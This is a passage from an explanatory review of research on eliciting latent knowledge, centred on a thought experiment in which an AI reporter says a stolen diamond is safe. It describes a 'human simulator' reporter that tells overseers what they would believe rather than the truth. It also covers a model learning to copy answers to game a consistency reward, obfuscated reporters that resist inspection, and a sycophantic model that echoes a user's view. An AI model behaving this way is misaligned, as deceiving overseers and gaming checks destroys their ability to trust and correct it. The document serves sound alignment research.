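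The test can also filter answers. Lin and colleagues sampled repeatedly until the first and third answers agreed, which took 3.97 attempts on average. On GSM8K problems that another program had altered, for example by inserting a condition that changes the solution, this substantially improved accuracy for most models. An exception was the Qwen models on problems with added irrelevant information, where the worked examples in the prompt lowered accuracy more than the filter raised it. On altered CruxEval problems, filtering helped the Llama models and hurt the others. On the original GSM8K problems, it added little or nothing to what worked examples achieved alone.

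Using agreement as a training reward raised accuracy slightly more on the altered GSM8K problems. But the model writes all three answers in one piece of text, so it can learn the shortcut of copying the first answer into the third. Lin and colleagues had to stop training early to prevent this. They suggest that developers could remove the shortcut by running the three steps separately, so the model can't see its first answer when it gives the third, though this takes more computation.

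Closing the shortcut would not expose a human simulator. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond but the video still shows it. The human simulator says the diamond is there. It says the diamond would be gone if someone took it away, and there again if they then put it back. The direct translator says the diamond is not there, that one would be there if someone put it on the pedestal, and that it would be gone again if they then took it away. Both reporters pass because reversing a change returns each to its original answer. The experiments do not involve hidden facts either, since each problem contains everything needed to work out the answer.

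### Predicting what the model would have said

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) use what-if questions to train a model to write reasoning that reflects what determines its answer. In their main experiments, they add a cue to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer, and run the model with and without the cue. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and answer from the run with the cue and predicts the model's answer without the cue. Training rewards reasoning that leads the simulator to a correct prediction.

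When the reasoning misleads the simulator, the model being trained gets up to ten attempts to rewrite it into a version that works. Hase and Potts found this about five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone. The training rewards the model for saying when a cue changes its answer and for not claiming an influence that wasn't there, but it doesn't discourage the model from following cues.

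They scored the simulator on how well it detected the influence of cues, combining the share of real cases it caught with the share of false alarms it avoided. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, this score rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator caught 12 per cent of influenced answers before training and 87 per cent afterwards, with a false-alarm rate below 3 per cent.

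The gains were much smaller for more general what-if questions, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most, where the simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the improvement came from changes in the model's answers, not from more informative reasoning. Training did not transfer between cues and these general questions in either direction.

The size of the improvement also depended on the type of cue. In an experiment with a large Qwen model, the score rose from 34 to 72 per cent for cues that favoured an answer, but only from 53 to 57 per cent for cues that counted against one, such as a fake code comment marking an option as incorrect.

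Hase and Potts can reward accurate reasoning because they can observe the what-if outcome by removing the cue and running the model again. Nobody can run a similar test to see what the vault would look like without a screen that only the AI knows about. Developers could ask the predictor to forecast the video for a different action sequence, perhaps one that ends with a robot arm sweeping the space in front of the lens. That would amount to adding a sensor, and it would fail if the tampering could survive the sweep.

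The method might still help if it made a human simulator reveal its reasoning. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model agrees with her without mentioning her opinion as a reason. After training, its reasoning first concludes that eating the doughnut was wrong, then states that it will change its answer to match her view. A reporter that disclosed its reasoning in the same way would write that the diamond is gone but that people watching the video will think it is safe. Hase and Potts did not test hidden facts of this kind. Their training also did not transfer between their two sorts of what-if question, which gives little reason to expect such disclosure where developers could not train for it directly.

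## Using the structure of a rich language to fix the translation

People know many sentences that connect their words to one another. Developers could use these connections to work out which of the AI's concepts each word stands for, much as a codebreaker solves a substitution cipher without the key. The hope is that a rich enough language fits the AI's model of the world in only one way.

Suppose the predictor has 20 concepts, people have 20 words for the same things, and nobody knows which word goes with which concept. There are 20! ways to pair them, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ or 2⁶¹. People also know that certain sentences are true, such as "diamonds scratch glass". Each pairing translates such a sentence into a claim about the predictor's concepts that is either true or false in the predictor's model. If each new sentence rules out half of the remaining wrong pairings, 61 sentences leave about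 one wrong pairing on average. After 70 sentences, the chance that any wrong pairing is left is about 1 in 500.

Pairings that are nearly right take more sentences to reject. If a pairing mixes up only two words, only sentences that mention one of them can expose the error. When each sentence connects two random words, about four sentences in five mention neither. Developers would need about 100 sentences for a 99 per cent chance of rejecting all 190 such mix-ups, which is still a tiny fraction of the sentences people know.

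An ordinary wrong pairing has a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of satisfying k independent sentences, but the human simulator satisfies them all. It connects "diamond" with whatever a person would take for a diamond after seeing the footage, so every sentence that people expect to be true comes out true. Christiano's two-headed proposal used the richness of language differently, to offset the bits that the direct translator needs.

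### Translating without a dictionary

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues studied a version of this problem in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022). They asked when a program could learn to translate, say, sperm whale calls into English without examples of correct translations.

Their learner has m texts x₁, …, xₘ in the source language and a family of candidate translators f. It also has a prior ρ, a probability distribution that gives more weight to English texts that are more plausible as translations. A language model could supply this prior. The learner picks the translator that minimises

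log 1/ρ(f(x₁)) + … + log 1/ρ(f(xₘ)),

which is the one whose translations are most plausible overall. Its error is the proportion of source texts that it translates differently from the correct translator.

Goldwasser and colleagues analyse two simple models of language. In the first, each sentence describes how one thing is related to another, such as one animal eating another. In their example, one of three Welsh sentences is "bwytaodd siarc siarc". The only English sentence that repeats an animal is about sharks eating sharks, so "siarc" probably means shark. Another Welsh sentence pairs "siarc" with "eog", which must then mean salmon, because salmon is the only other animal that appears with sharks in English.

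Suppose English has n concepts, each linked to d others on average, and the source language covers r of them. Let α, between 0 and 1, measure how far the two languages agree about the links. The translator works word by word, so there are n!/(n − r)! candidates, or 20! if both languages have 20 concepts. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with at least 99 per cent probability, the error is at most a constant times

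log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m).

More text shrinks only the second term, because some ambiguities may remain even with unlimited text. For example, several groups of three animals may be linked in the same pattern. A more complex language, with more links per concept, makes such coincidences rarer and so shrinks the first term. In simulations with 10 English concepts, translation became more accurate as the source language covered more of them.

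The guarantee requires a large language. With unlimited text, nearly perfect agreement and half of all possible links present, the full theorem, with its stated constants, guarantees an error below 10 per cent only for languages with at least about 56,000 concepts. The actual error may be much smaller than this bound.

The second model assumes nothing about the structure of the source language. It assumes only that some texts are nonsense in any language, such as one about dying three times tomorrow. A wrong translator will sometimes turn a sensible source text into nonsense, which exposes it. If a fraction α of all texts are nonsense, the source language has |T| texts and there are |Θ| candidate translators, the error is at most a constant times

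log |Θ| / (α min(m, |T|)).

For the 20! pairings, with half of all texts nonsense, the full theorem guarantees an error below 10 per cent from about 5,800 texts, provided the language has at least 16 times that many. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor for every family of translators of a given size. Accurate translation therefore requires a translator that is simple compared with the language. They think this is realistic because a translator needs to know less than a model that writes text. For example, it can translate a sentence about calves nursing from their mothers without knowing that calves do this.

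### Why the human simulator gets the best score

Goldwasser and colleagues explain why lies in a translation tend to make it incoherent or implausible. Suppose the correct translation of a whale's message is that it has just come back from the reef, where there were many sea turtles. If a translator changes "reef" to "ocean basin" in the first paragraph only, the message becomes incoherent. GPT-3, an early large language model, gave the correct text a probability of about 10⁻²² and the incoherent one 10⁻²⁶. Changing the word in both paragraphs restores coherence, but turtles don't live deep in ocean basins, so the probability is still only about 10⁻²⁵. The translator would then have to change "turtles" as well, and would eventually get caught in what they call a "web of deceit".

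A human simulator avoids this because it reports whatever people find most plausible. The learner would even prefer it to the direct translator, because its sum is lower. Suppose 20 of 1,000 vault runs contain a hidden theft, and a person who sees a clean video gives such a theft a probability of 0.1 per cent. With logarithms to base 2, each report of a theft adds about 10 to the sum, while each report of a safe diamond adds about 0.0014. The direct translator's sum is about 201, while the human simulator's is 1.4 because it reports a safe diamond every time.

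The theorems avoid this result through their assumptions. In the second model, chance determines which texts are nonsense, independently of the candidate translators, so a wrong translator can't be built to avoid nonsense. The human simulator, however, is built from the same expectations that the learner uses to judge it.

Goldwasser and colleagues also focus on translators that never give two different source texts the same translation. This requirement rules out the plain human simulator, which describes a safe diamond and a perfectly hidden theft identically. But it also rules out honest translation from a finer ontology, since many arrangements of atoms count as the same diamond in the same place. And a human simulator could meet the requirement by encoding the difference in some irrelevant detail, as with the invented events on the far side of the moon. Goldwasser and colleagues sketch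 an extension that allows different texts to share a translation.

In *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025) propose a way to detect bad translators from their English output alone. Developers translate a conversation one turn at a time, then check how often the turns make more sense in their original order than when shuffled. A translator that invents fluent but unrelated sentences should fail. In tests on constructed languages and human languages with little available data, the scores correlated highly with scores based on correct translations. They acknowledge, however, that two beings could talk through a wrong translator and both find the conversation natural.

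A human simulator would probably pass this test too. If it describes a video in segments, its descriptions follow the order of events on screen, so shuffling them makes the story less coherent, just as it would with an honest account.

### Asking a model what Klingon means

Christiano had already presented translation as an alignment problem in his 2020 post *unsupervised translation as a safety problem*. He imagines training a language model on English and Klingon (the alien language from *Star Trek*) without translated pairs or bilingual speakers. The model becomes fluent in both, so in some sense it has learned what Klingon sentences mean. He wants to train it to explain them as well as it can, for example by telling the user that a word refers to a small animal, perhaps something like a frog.

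Ordinary human feedback doesn't work here, because a person who knows no Klingon can't judge which of two explanations is better. Debate is also difficult to use. If one AI claims that "qapla" means great success and another that it means minor success, the evidence consists of weak hints spread over many phrases. To interpret each phrase, the debaters would have to agree on what its other words mean, which may be just as hard as settling the meaning of "qapla".

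Christiano suggests training a helper model to explain Klingon phrases to a person, who then predicts the next word of a text. Training rewards the helper when the person predicts well. The person could later use the helper to judge proposed translations. Christiano calls this a vague hope. Its success depends on preferring the right kind of helper, since a helper that is just a second copy of the Klingon model would also do well.

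One commenter points out that a helper could lead the person to the right word with a false explanation. If the next word is Klingon for "pineapple", the helper could claim that the text is about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza, even if the text is only a list of fruit. Another comment suggests that wrong meanings would usually produce wrong predictions, though perhaps not often enough to correct the helper.

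In the SmartVault, a false explanation can lead to perfect predictions. Suppose the person has to predict the next video frame after a hidden theft. If a helper falsely reports that the diamond is safe, the person expects to see a diamond on screen, and the camera shows one.

### Aligning two models without pairs

Neural networks give some reason to think that structure can determine a translation. An embedding model represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two models can produce completely different lists for the same text, but the pattern of similarities between texts may be much the same in both.

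Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, used this pattern to translate between models. Their method, vec2vec, maps each model's embeddings into a shared space and then out into the other model's space. Its training objective has several parts:

- A second network should be unable to tell translated embeddings from real ones.
- An embedding should come back nearly unchanged if vec2vec maps it into the shared space and back, or translates it into the other model's space and back.
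- Texts that are similar in one space should remain similar in the other.

Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on a million passages for each model, with no passage in common. They translated the embeddings of new texts and looked for the nearest match among 8,192 embeddings from the other model. Across all pairs of five text models, the nearest match was correct 82 to 100 per cent of the time. Without translation, the embeddings already matched almost perfectly for pairs built on the same type of network but almost never for the other pairs, which therefore needed the structure that vec2vec found.

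Success depended heavily on the consistency requirements. For one pair of models, removing either the round trip between the two models or the preservation of similarities reduced the success rate from 91 per cent to about zero. The success rate also rose with the amount of data, from 1 per cent with 10,000 embeddings from one of the two models to 81 per cent with 50,000.

The method was less reliable outside its training data. On medical records, success rates ranged from 1 to 100 per cent, depending on the pair of models. Translations to or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images, succeeded between 0 and 72 per cent of the time. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it from several starting points and kept the best result. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) pursues the same goal with linear transformations, a much smaller family of candidate translators. *Platonic Representations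 in the Human Brain* (2026) tests whether the idea extends to brain activity.

Jha and colleagues consider their results strong evidence that text models converge on a shared structure. Critics have questioned earlier evidence for this, which relied on similarity scores. Researchers at EPFL found that raw scores rise with the number of dimensions even when two representations are unrelated, and that picking the best match among many pairs of layers inflates them further. Other researchers found that the similarity between image and language models falls sharply when a test uses millions of samples instead of about a thousand, and that what remains reflects only broad overlap in meaning. These criticisms don't directly undermine vec2vec's results on text, because finding the right embedding among 8,192 is a much stricter test than a similarity score. But they are a reason to be cautious about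 claims of convergence between models that learn from different kinds of data.

A human and an AI may also differ in what they know. A person watching the vault has no belief that corresponds to the AI's knowledge of a hidden theft, whereas two text models can both represent everything in a passage. Making translated embeddings look like real ones could therefore favour the human simulator. For example, if the AI knows of 20 thefts in 1,000 runs and people expect one, honest translations won't look like a typical sample of human beliefs.

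### Why structure may not fix meaning

Philosophers have long doubted that structure alone can determine what words refer to. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman criticised Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. He pointed out that any collection with enough members can be arranged to have a given structure, so on Russell's view we would know little more than how many things exist. In *Models and Reality* (1980), Hilary Putnam argued that even an ideal theory can be true under many interpretations of its words. Adding a theory of what the words refer to doesn't help, because its words need interpreting too.

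This problem didn't affect the count of 61 sentences, which was based on the assumption that developers already knew what "scratch" meant in the predictor's model. A relation between 20 things either holds or doesn't for each of 400 ordered pairs, so there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible relations. If training can set the relation as well as the pairing, it can make every sentence true under any of the 20! pairings by making "scratching" a relation that holds for the pairs the sentences require.

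For ELK, this means that a reporter can technically be a translator and still be useless. Training selects for an interpretation of the predictor's activations that makes people's answers true, and such interpretations are easy to find. A reporter could predict what a person would say and then construct an interpretation under which it is true. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any consistent set of first-order sentences has an interpretation that makes them all true. A reporter could also take "the diamond is in the vault" to refer to the predictor's record of what the person believes about the diamond.

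One reply is that some interpretations are much simpler than others. An arbitrary relation between 20 things takes 400 bits to specify, but pointing to one the predictor already computes might take only a few. The philosopher David Lewis answered Putnam similarly in 1984, arguing that when several candidates fit a word's use, the word refers to the most natural one. This reply works well against scrambled interpretations but less well against the human simulator, because "what the person believes" can also be a simple and natural part of a predictor that models people.

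Another reply is to look at how the predictor works instead of relying only on answers about the vault. Experts in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, could explain what particular parts of the predictor do, and developers could train the reporter on their explanations. They could also trace each concept from the point in training where it first appears. A word's history can help fix its meaning. For example, "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846. But experts can't yet explain large networks this thoroughly, and the reporter would learn any systematic mistakes they made.

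### Concepts that two agents must share

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions that guarantee a translation exists. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each agent uses a latent variable to explain how X₁ and X₂ are related, but the two agents may use different ones.

Alice's latent variable is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

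- Mediation: given the value of the latent variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines the value of the latent variable, and so does X₂ alone.

For example, let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two separate regions of a gas at equilibrium. Temperature is approximately natural because we can estimate it very precisely from either region, and once we know it, the details of one region give us almost no further information about the other.

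The theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's latent variables both satisfy mediation. Alice can then guarantee that hers is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If Alice's variable is natural, it can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂, so it is part of the information they share. Bob's variable must carry all of that shared information, so it determines Alice's. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable. Alice's guarantee must cover both choices, so each must determine her variable on its own, which is the redundancy condition.

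The result also holds approximately. If mediation fails by at most ε₁ bits and redundancy by at most ε₂, Bob's variable leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. In one example, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often in the first batch. The second batch leaves on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side that was. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about it.

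Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss tampering, but a small example shows how their conditions apply to it. Suppose two cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and there are three possibilities. If the diamond is safe, both videos show it. After an open theft, both show an empty pedestal. After a hidden theft, both still show a diamond.

| Latent variable | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the diamond is present | no | no |
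| Which of the three possibilities is true | yes | no |
| Whether the videos show a diamond | yes | yes |

The diamond's presence fails mediation because, even if we know that the diamond is gone, we can still predict one video from the other. It fails redundancy because a video can show a diamond whether the real one is safe or has been secretly stolen. The only natural variable in the table is whether the diamond appears to be there. The theorem therefore guarantees that the AI's latent variable determines what the human simulator reports, but not that it determines what the direct translator should report.

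The approximate version doesn't solve this problem. Suppose there are no open thefts and one run in 1,000 ends in a hidden theft. Each video leaves 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the diamond, so the diamond's presence is very nearly natural. But the theorem allows Bob's variable to leave up to 0.023 bits of uncertainty, which is more than the total uncertainty about hidden thefts, so his variable could miss every one of them and still satisfy the guarantee.

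Developers could include other observations, such as what someone would find on entering the vault. A thief might be unable to fake these, in which case the diamond's presence could become natural. But a person who thinks the diamond is safe and an AI that knows it is gone will disagree about what the visitor will find, and the theorem requires their predictions to match.

Natural latents are more useful for the other part of ontology identification, where the AI and the human expect the same observations but use different concepts. Even there, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell note that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

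### Whether a translation would have to include human values

Another argument concerns the knowledge that an automatic method for ontology identification would require, assuming developers had one. The method receives a predictor and correct answers to a yes-or-no question in a limited set of easy cases. It must produce a reporter that never answers yes when the correct answer is no, and that answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

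Developers could add the newly answered cases to the easy set, train another predictor and apply the method again. If they could always find a predictor that computed something useful for the next step, the process would not stop until it had answered every case correctly, but nobody has shown that it would reach that point.

Some of those cases would be very strange. Suppose a surgical robot turns a pet dog into its mirror image. The dog seems healthy but starves, because its body can't use any food on Earth. If the robot does the same to a diamond, the owner has no reason to mind. Rotating the dog or moving it across the room does no harm either. To extend the words "healthy" and "diamond" correctly, the method would have to account for which changes matter for which things, and this seems to depend on what people value. Proponents of the argument doubt that a finite set of answers to plain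 factual questions could contain this information. They suspect the method is impossible but have no formal proof.

Critics reply that the argument starts with questions that have clear answers, then draws its conclusion from cases where the words themselves become unclear. ELK covers only questions with clear answers. Whether the dog can eat ordinary food has a factual answer, even if it is unclear whether the dog counts as healthy. The assumption that developers can always find another useful predictor also becomes stronger as the set of cases grows. If that set includes questions about the limits of human concepts, it isn't surprising that the assumption has strange consequences.

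Another critic suggests that the reporter could label such cases ambiguous. A planner could then choose actions for which the answer is clearly yes, and nobody would have to decide what counts as a diamond in every possible situation. Proponents answer that deciding when to stop extending its answers to new cases also requires the method to use knowledge of human values, since it would have to treat mirroring a dog as risky but rotating it as safe. A commenter replies that some extensions are safe without such knowledge, such as the logical consequences of the answers in the training data. The process might then stop well before it had answered every question.

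These replies are persuasive for the stolen diamond, because whether a thief has carried it out of the building doesn't depend on anyone's values. The requirement that the reporter never wrongly answer yes is harder to meet. If each round had a 1 per cent chance of producing a false yes, the chance of at least one in 100 rounds would be 63 per cent, and later reporters would learn from the error. A human simulator could wrongly answer yes in the first round, at the first hidden theft.

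## Penalising a reporter for its cost and for what it reads

The direct translator and the human simulator may give the same answers in training, but they compute them differently. Developers could therefore score a reporter on its workings as well as its answers, by training it to minimise

answer loss + λ × penalty,

where the penalty measures something about the computation and the constant λ sets how much it counts. If the two reporters tie on answer loss, training should prefer the one with the lower penalty. Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty that is always lower for the direct translator. They don't find one, though some of their candidates make the human simulator's job harder.

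### Complexity, and a world made of cells

The human simulator must contain a model of how people think the world works, because it has to work out what a person would conclude from the video. The direct translator only needs a mapping from each human concept to its representation in the predictor. This suggests penalising the reporter's complexity, for instance with a penalty on the sum of its squared parameters. Developers could widen the difference in complexity by training a separate reporter for one narrow kind of question, such as where the diamonds are. The direct translator would then need only a few definitions, while the human simulator would still need most of its model of human thinking.

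But the human model has a fixed size, whereas the definitions get longer as the predictor becomes more detailed. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor tracks solid bodies, the direct translator needs a rule for which bodies are people. If it tracks molecules, the direct translator also needs a rule for which molecules make up a body, and atoms and fields would require more rules still. The human simulator only needs the video, so it stays as simple as before.

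Christiano and colleagues make this precise with their own version of the Game of Life. People again see only how many cells are on in each block, and they explain the changing counts in terms of objects. For example, a glider in the cells is, to them, an object called D that has size 5 and moves diagonally. They also know that "active" regions throw off a D in 2 per cent of steps.

The direct translator finds where the Ds will be by searching the predictor's forecast for the glider's pattern of cells, so it has to store a pattern for every object. The human simulator infers the objects from the counts, so it stores the rules people use.

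An object's pattern takes up to 100 bits to store in a 10 by 10 square and up to a million in a 1,000 by 1,000 square, but the rule "moves diagonally" is equally short for both. So if the objects are large enough, the human simulator is simpler. It can also be faster, because matching a pattern requires checking every cell, whereas people's observations become coarser as the objects grow.

Christiano and colleagues admit that the layers of physics are not very realistic and that complexity can't grow without limit in a finite world, but they find it plausible that translating from existing neural networks is already quite complex.

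### Computation time

A penalty on computation time looks more promising. To answer even one question, the human simulator has to work out what best explains the whole video, while the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred. Looking things up takes longer in a huge predictor, because if it has 10¹³ variables, almost any answer may depend on a great many of them. But a bigger predictor also does more of the inference in advance, so the direct translator's advantage could grow along with its computation time.

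Whether the penalty favours translation depends on how hard the human simulator's reasoning is. Some inferences are practically impossible, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form. If the training questions required many inferences that the predictor had made and the human simulator could not easily repeat, the penalty would favour translation. But the human simulator may not need to make hard inferences to score perfectly in training. Both reporters could fail on an encrypted message, and people can only label cases they understand.

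Developers would therefore need a dataset in which the inferences were hard and translation was the fastest way to make them. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that such a dataset exists, and they are much more hopeful about a time penalty than about a complexity penalty. They also suggest combining the time penalty with checks for consistency across situations, which make a dishonest reporter do more computation.

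### Reading what the predictor computes last

The predictor forecasts the video at the end of its computation. The human simulator needs that forecast, but the direct translator can stop earlier, at the variables that describe the diamond. Developers could let a reporter choose which of the predictor's variables to read, and penalise it for all the computation that produced them. They would also penalise the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the rest itself.

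For example, suppose the predictor uses one unit of computation to work through each minute of an hour of events. A robber puts up a screen at minute 10 and takes the diamond at minute 20, and the screen tears at minute 50. The direct translator can report the theft after 20 units. The human simulator has to read on to minute 50 to find out that people will notice the theft.

A more careful robber defeats this penalty. He makes the camera show a safe diamond whatever happens, and steals the real one only if nobody can detect the theft. If he tampers with the camera at minute 10 and decides whether to steal at minute 20, people's future belief is settled ten minutes before the diamond's fate. A reporter could exploit this by answering "safe" as soon as it can show that either the diamond will be safe or people will think it is.

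This shortcut can do well in training. If the robber gives up at minute 20, the diamond is safe, and the shortcut gives the right answer at half the direct translator's cost. But it also answers "safe" if he goes through with the theft.

Such a reporter might translate honestly whenever it had no shortcut available. Christiano and colleagues suggest that developers who knew the shortcuts could supply them separately, search for a translator that scored well alongside them, and then discard the shortcuts. In practice, developers wouldn't know the shortcuts in advance, so training would have to find them in a form that people could use. Christiano and colleagues think there is a less than 50% chance of improving the penalties enough that a typical bad reporter would contain a translator.

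Six entries in ARC's contest won prizes for other ways of limiting what a reporter reads. As ARC explains, each runs into a difficulty of its own:

- If the reporter chooses its variables case by case and pays for each one, it sometimes needs fewer of them to determine what people will believe than to determine what is true.
- If developers fix a small set of variables for each question, an honest reporter may be unable to answer, because a predictor needn't store a given kind of fact in a predictable place.
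- If developers show many reporters different random selections, they hope that some selections will allow translation but not simulation. When simulation needs far fewer variables, nearly every selection that allows translation may allow simulation too.

### Working with only one predictor

The penalty on reporters that work with many predictors relies on the direct translator being closely tied to the details of one predictor. A direct translator might test for a diamond by checking whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, and its answers would become nonsense if those variables came to mean something else. The human simulator needs only the video, so it can work with many predictors and incurs the penalty.

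Ideally the penalty would be the logarithm of the number of predictors that the reporter works with. Nobody can count them, so Christiano and colleagues propose searching for a simpler predictor that still makes the reporter's answers look plausible. The more the search can simplify the predictor while keeping the answers plausible, the larger the penalty.

A human simulator can still escape the penalty by making one random spot check before each answer to see whether it is reading the expected predictor. This check adds little complexity only if the predictor is simple to describe. One might object that no realistic predictor is, because even if physics has simple laws, the predictor must also know that rooms tend to contain people, and how people behave. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this objection saves the penalty, because the human simulator accounts for the human part of the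 predictor just as well as the direct translator does, but they don't consider the question completely settled.

Penalising reporters that are easy to adapt, as two contest entries proposed, doesn't reliably catch this reporter either. ARC replies that the reporter could be obfuscated, so that its code works normally but is too scrambled for anyone to usefully modify. Adapting it would be as hard as training a new human simulator from scratch. Obfuscation also defeats proposals to look inside a reporter for a model of human beliefs, for instance by testing how little it must be changed to predict human behaviour well. If human simulation is much simpler than translation, even an obfuscated human simulator can be simpler than a translator.

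### Compressing what the reporter sees

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and another entrant called "P", won prizes for proposals to compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it. A separate model would produce a summary that lets the reporter answer a large set of questions but doesn't let anyone reconstruct the video. This should make it hard for the reporter to predict what people would conclude from the video.

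But the compressor still has access to everything, so it can do the human simulation itself. It computes how probable a person would find each possible set of answers and uses those probabilities to encode the answers as briefly as possible. The summary contains only the answers to the chosen questions, including every mistake a person would make, so the video can't be recovered from it. It is shorter than any summary that would help with direct translation, because it omits everything about the predictor's state that means nothing to a person.

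ARC isn't sure that a compressor could do this with a realistic amount of computation. The obvious method involves listing every possible world. ARC expects that the best practical compressor would translate directly in some places and imitate people in others. That would be better than imitating people everywhere, but the developers wouldn't know which answers to trust.

### Growing the reporter along with the predictor

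When a predictor is weak, translating from it may be the simplest way to answer questions. Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas won prizes for proposals that build on this idea. Developers would train a series of predictors, each slightly stronger than the last, and a reporter for each. The developers would penalise the change from one reporter to the next instead of the complexity of the final reporter. ARC notes that many machine-learning researchers hold a similar view, that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because this takes only small updates.

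A made-up example shows why this could work. Suppose a human simulator always takes 1,000 bits, while direct translation takes 500 bits for the weakest predictor and 10,000 for the strongest. A penalty on total complexity would favour the human simulator for the strongest predictor. But if each step requires only 20 bits of corrections to the translator, making them always adds less complexity than switching to the human simulator, which takes 1,000 bits.

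The argument fails if the predictor learns a new way of forecasting that has little in common with the old one. In the Game of Life, a predictor might reason about gliders at first and later about cells. It could begin by running both methods and giving the cell-based forecast 1 per cent of the weight, so its output would change smoothly. The reporter would still need a complete set of translations for the cells. If those take 10,000 bits, adding a human simulator for the new method would take far fewer. The reporter would then probably translate or simulate depending on how the predictor stores the fact in question.

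The predictor might itself translate between the two methods, for example by converting gliders into cells wherever it needed more detail, and the reporter could reuse that translation. ARC answers that a predictor may do better by using the same bits to improve the new method until it can drop the old one.

### Making the predictor think in human terms

The predictor's own forecasts could also be made to depend on translation. Alex Turner, on his blog TurnTrout, proposes that the predictor do part of its computation inside a simulation of the person who labels the data. An encoder translates the predictor's state into the simulated person's model of the world, the simulated person thinks, and a decoder translates the results back. If the simulated person gets a third of the time, the predictor runs for a third before and a third after. The encoder then translates the predictor's final state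 into the human model, and the reporter uses that to answer questions.

If the encoder only told the simulated person what a viewer of the video would believe, that third of the time would contribute nothing, because the predictor had already worked out the video. A faithful encoder should lead to better forecasts, because the person's thinking would then be useful. The encoder might still be faithful when the person is helping with the forecast and deceptive when the reporter is about to answer. Turner proposes varying the times at random so that the encoder can't distinguish the two cases. After training, the predictor can do all the thinking itself and use the encoder only for questions.

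Hubinger found a counterexample to the scheme. The encoder could show the simulated person what extra, imaginary cameras would record. In training this footage conveys the situation accurately, so the simulated person's thinking is about as useful as it would be with a faithful translation. Later, a thief may tamper in a way that would have made the imaginary cameras show the diamond in place too. The predictor then represents the diamond as gone, but the simulated person sees footage of it in place. Turner thinks it about 90 per cent likely that every simple design of this kind has a counterexample.

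ARC describes a stranger way to misuse the simulated person. The encoder could invent a room where a computer is running a calculation that the predictor needs, and make the result crucial to what happens next. The simulated person would then spend their time on the calculation, and their beliefs would have almost nothing to do with the vault.

### When two causes cannot be told apart

Every penalty discussed so far assumes that an efficient direct translator exists and that training only has to prefer it. Christiano questioned that assumption in 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*. A safe diamond and a hidden theft produce the same picture through different mechanisms, and he asked whether there is always an efficient way to tell from a predictor's computation which mechanism is responsible.

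His best candidate for a pair that might be intractable comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime. It picks a random whole number a below n, computes aⁿ, divides by n and passes n if the remainder is a. Every prime passes. The composite number 15 fails when a = 2, because the remainder is 8. But a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a.

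The smallest composite number that passes every time is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. A composite number n passes every time if it has no repeated prime factor and p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime factor p. A prime meets these conditions automatically because its only prime factor is itself. The number 561 meets them by coincidence, because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560.

In the analogy, a number passing the Fermat test corresponds to a camera showing a safe diamond, primes correspond to real safety, and Carmichael numbers correspond to tampering. People who had seen many numbers pass might form the idea of a prime to explain why. If they then search for a number that passes and also has a property that is rare among primes and common among composites, they may well find a Carmichael number. If the Fermat test is the only test available, they can't tell from its computation that the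 number isn't prime.

Mathematicians have better tests, such as Rabin-Miller, which here starts with 2⁵⁶⁰ and repeatedly halves the exponent. Dividing by 561 leaves remainders of 1 for 2⁵⁶⁰, 1 for 2²⁸⁰ and 67 for 2¹⁴⁰. Since 67² also leaves 1, and the only square roots of 1 modulo a prime are 1 and −1, 561 is composite. So this pair is not intractable, and Christiano knew of no pair that was.

He worries that gradient descent might learn something like the Fermat test but be unable to find the better one. Mathematicians had the weaker test for a long time before they found strong ones in the 1970s, and there is no obvious automatic way to turn the weaker test into a stronger one. He guessed there was perhaps a 20 per cent chance that some formal version of "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" was both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. He thinks the failure to find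 a counterexample is weak evidence for the claim, because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough to search for one.

If the claim is false, none of the penalties in the ELK report can work in such a case, because gradient descent has no efficient honest reporter to find, however low that reporter's penalty would be. Interpretability fails for the same reason. In a sense, the predictor would contain no knowledge of whether the diamond was safe. Christiano is reluctant to excuse the failure on those grounds, since an AI could still select actions that disempower people.

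### Stopping tampering without telling it apart

The Alignment Research Center post sets out three approaches that might still work.

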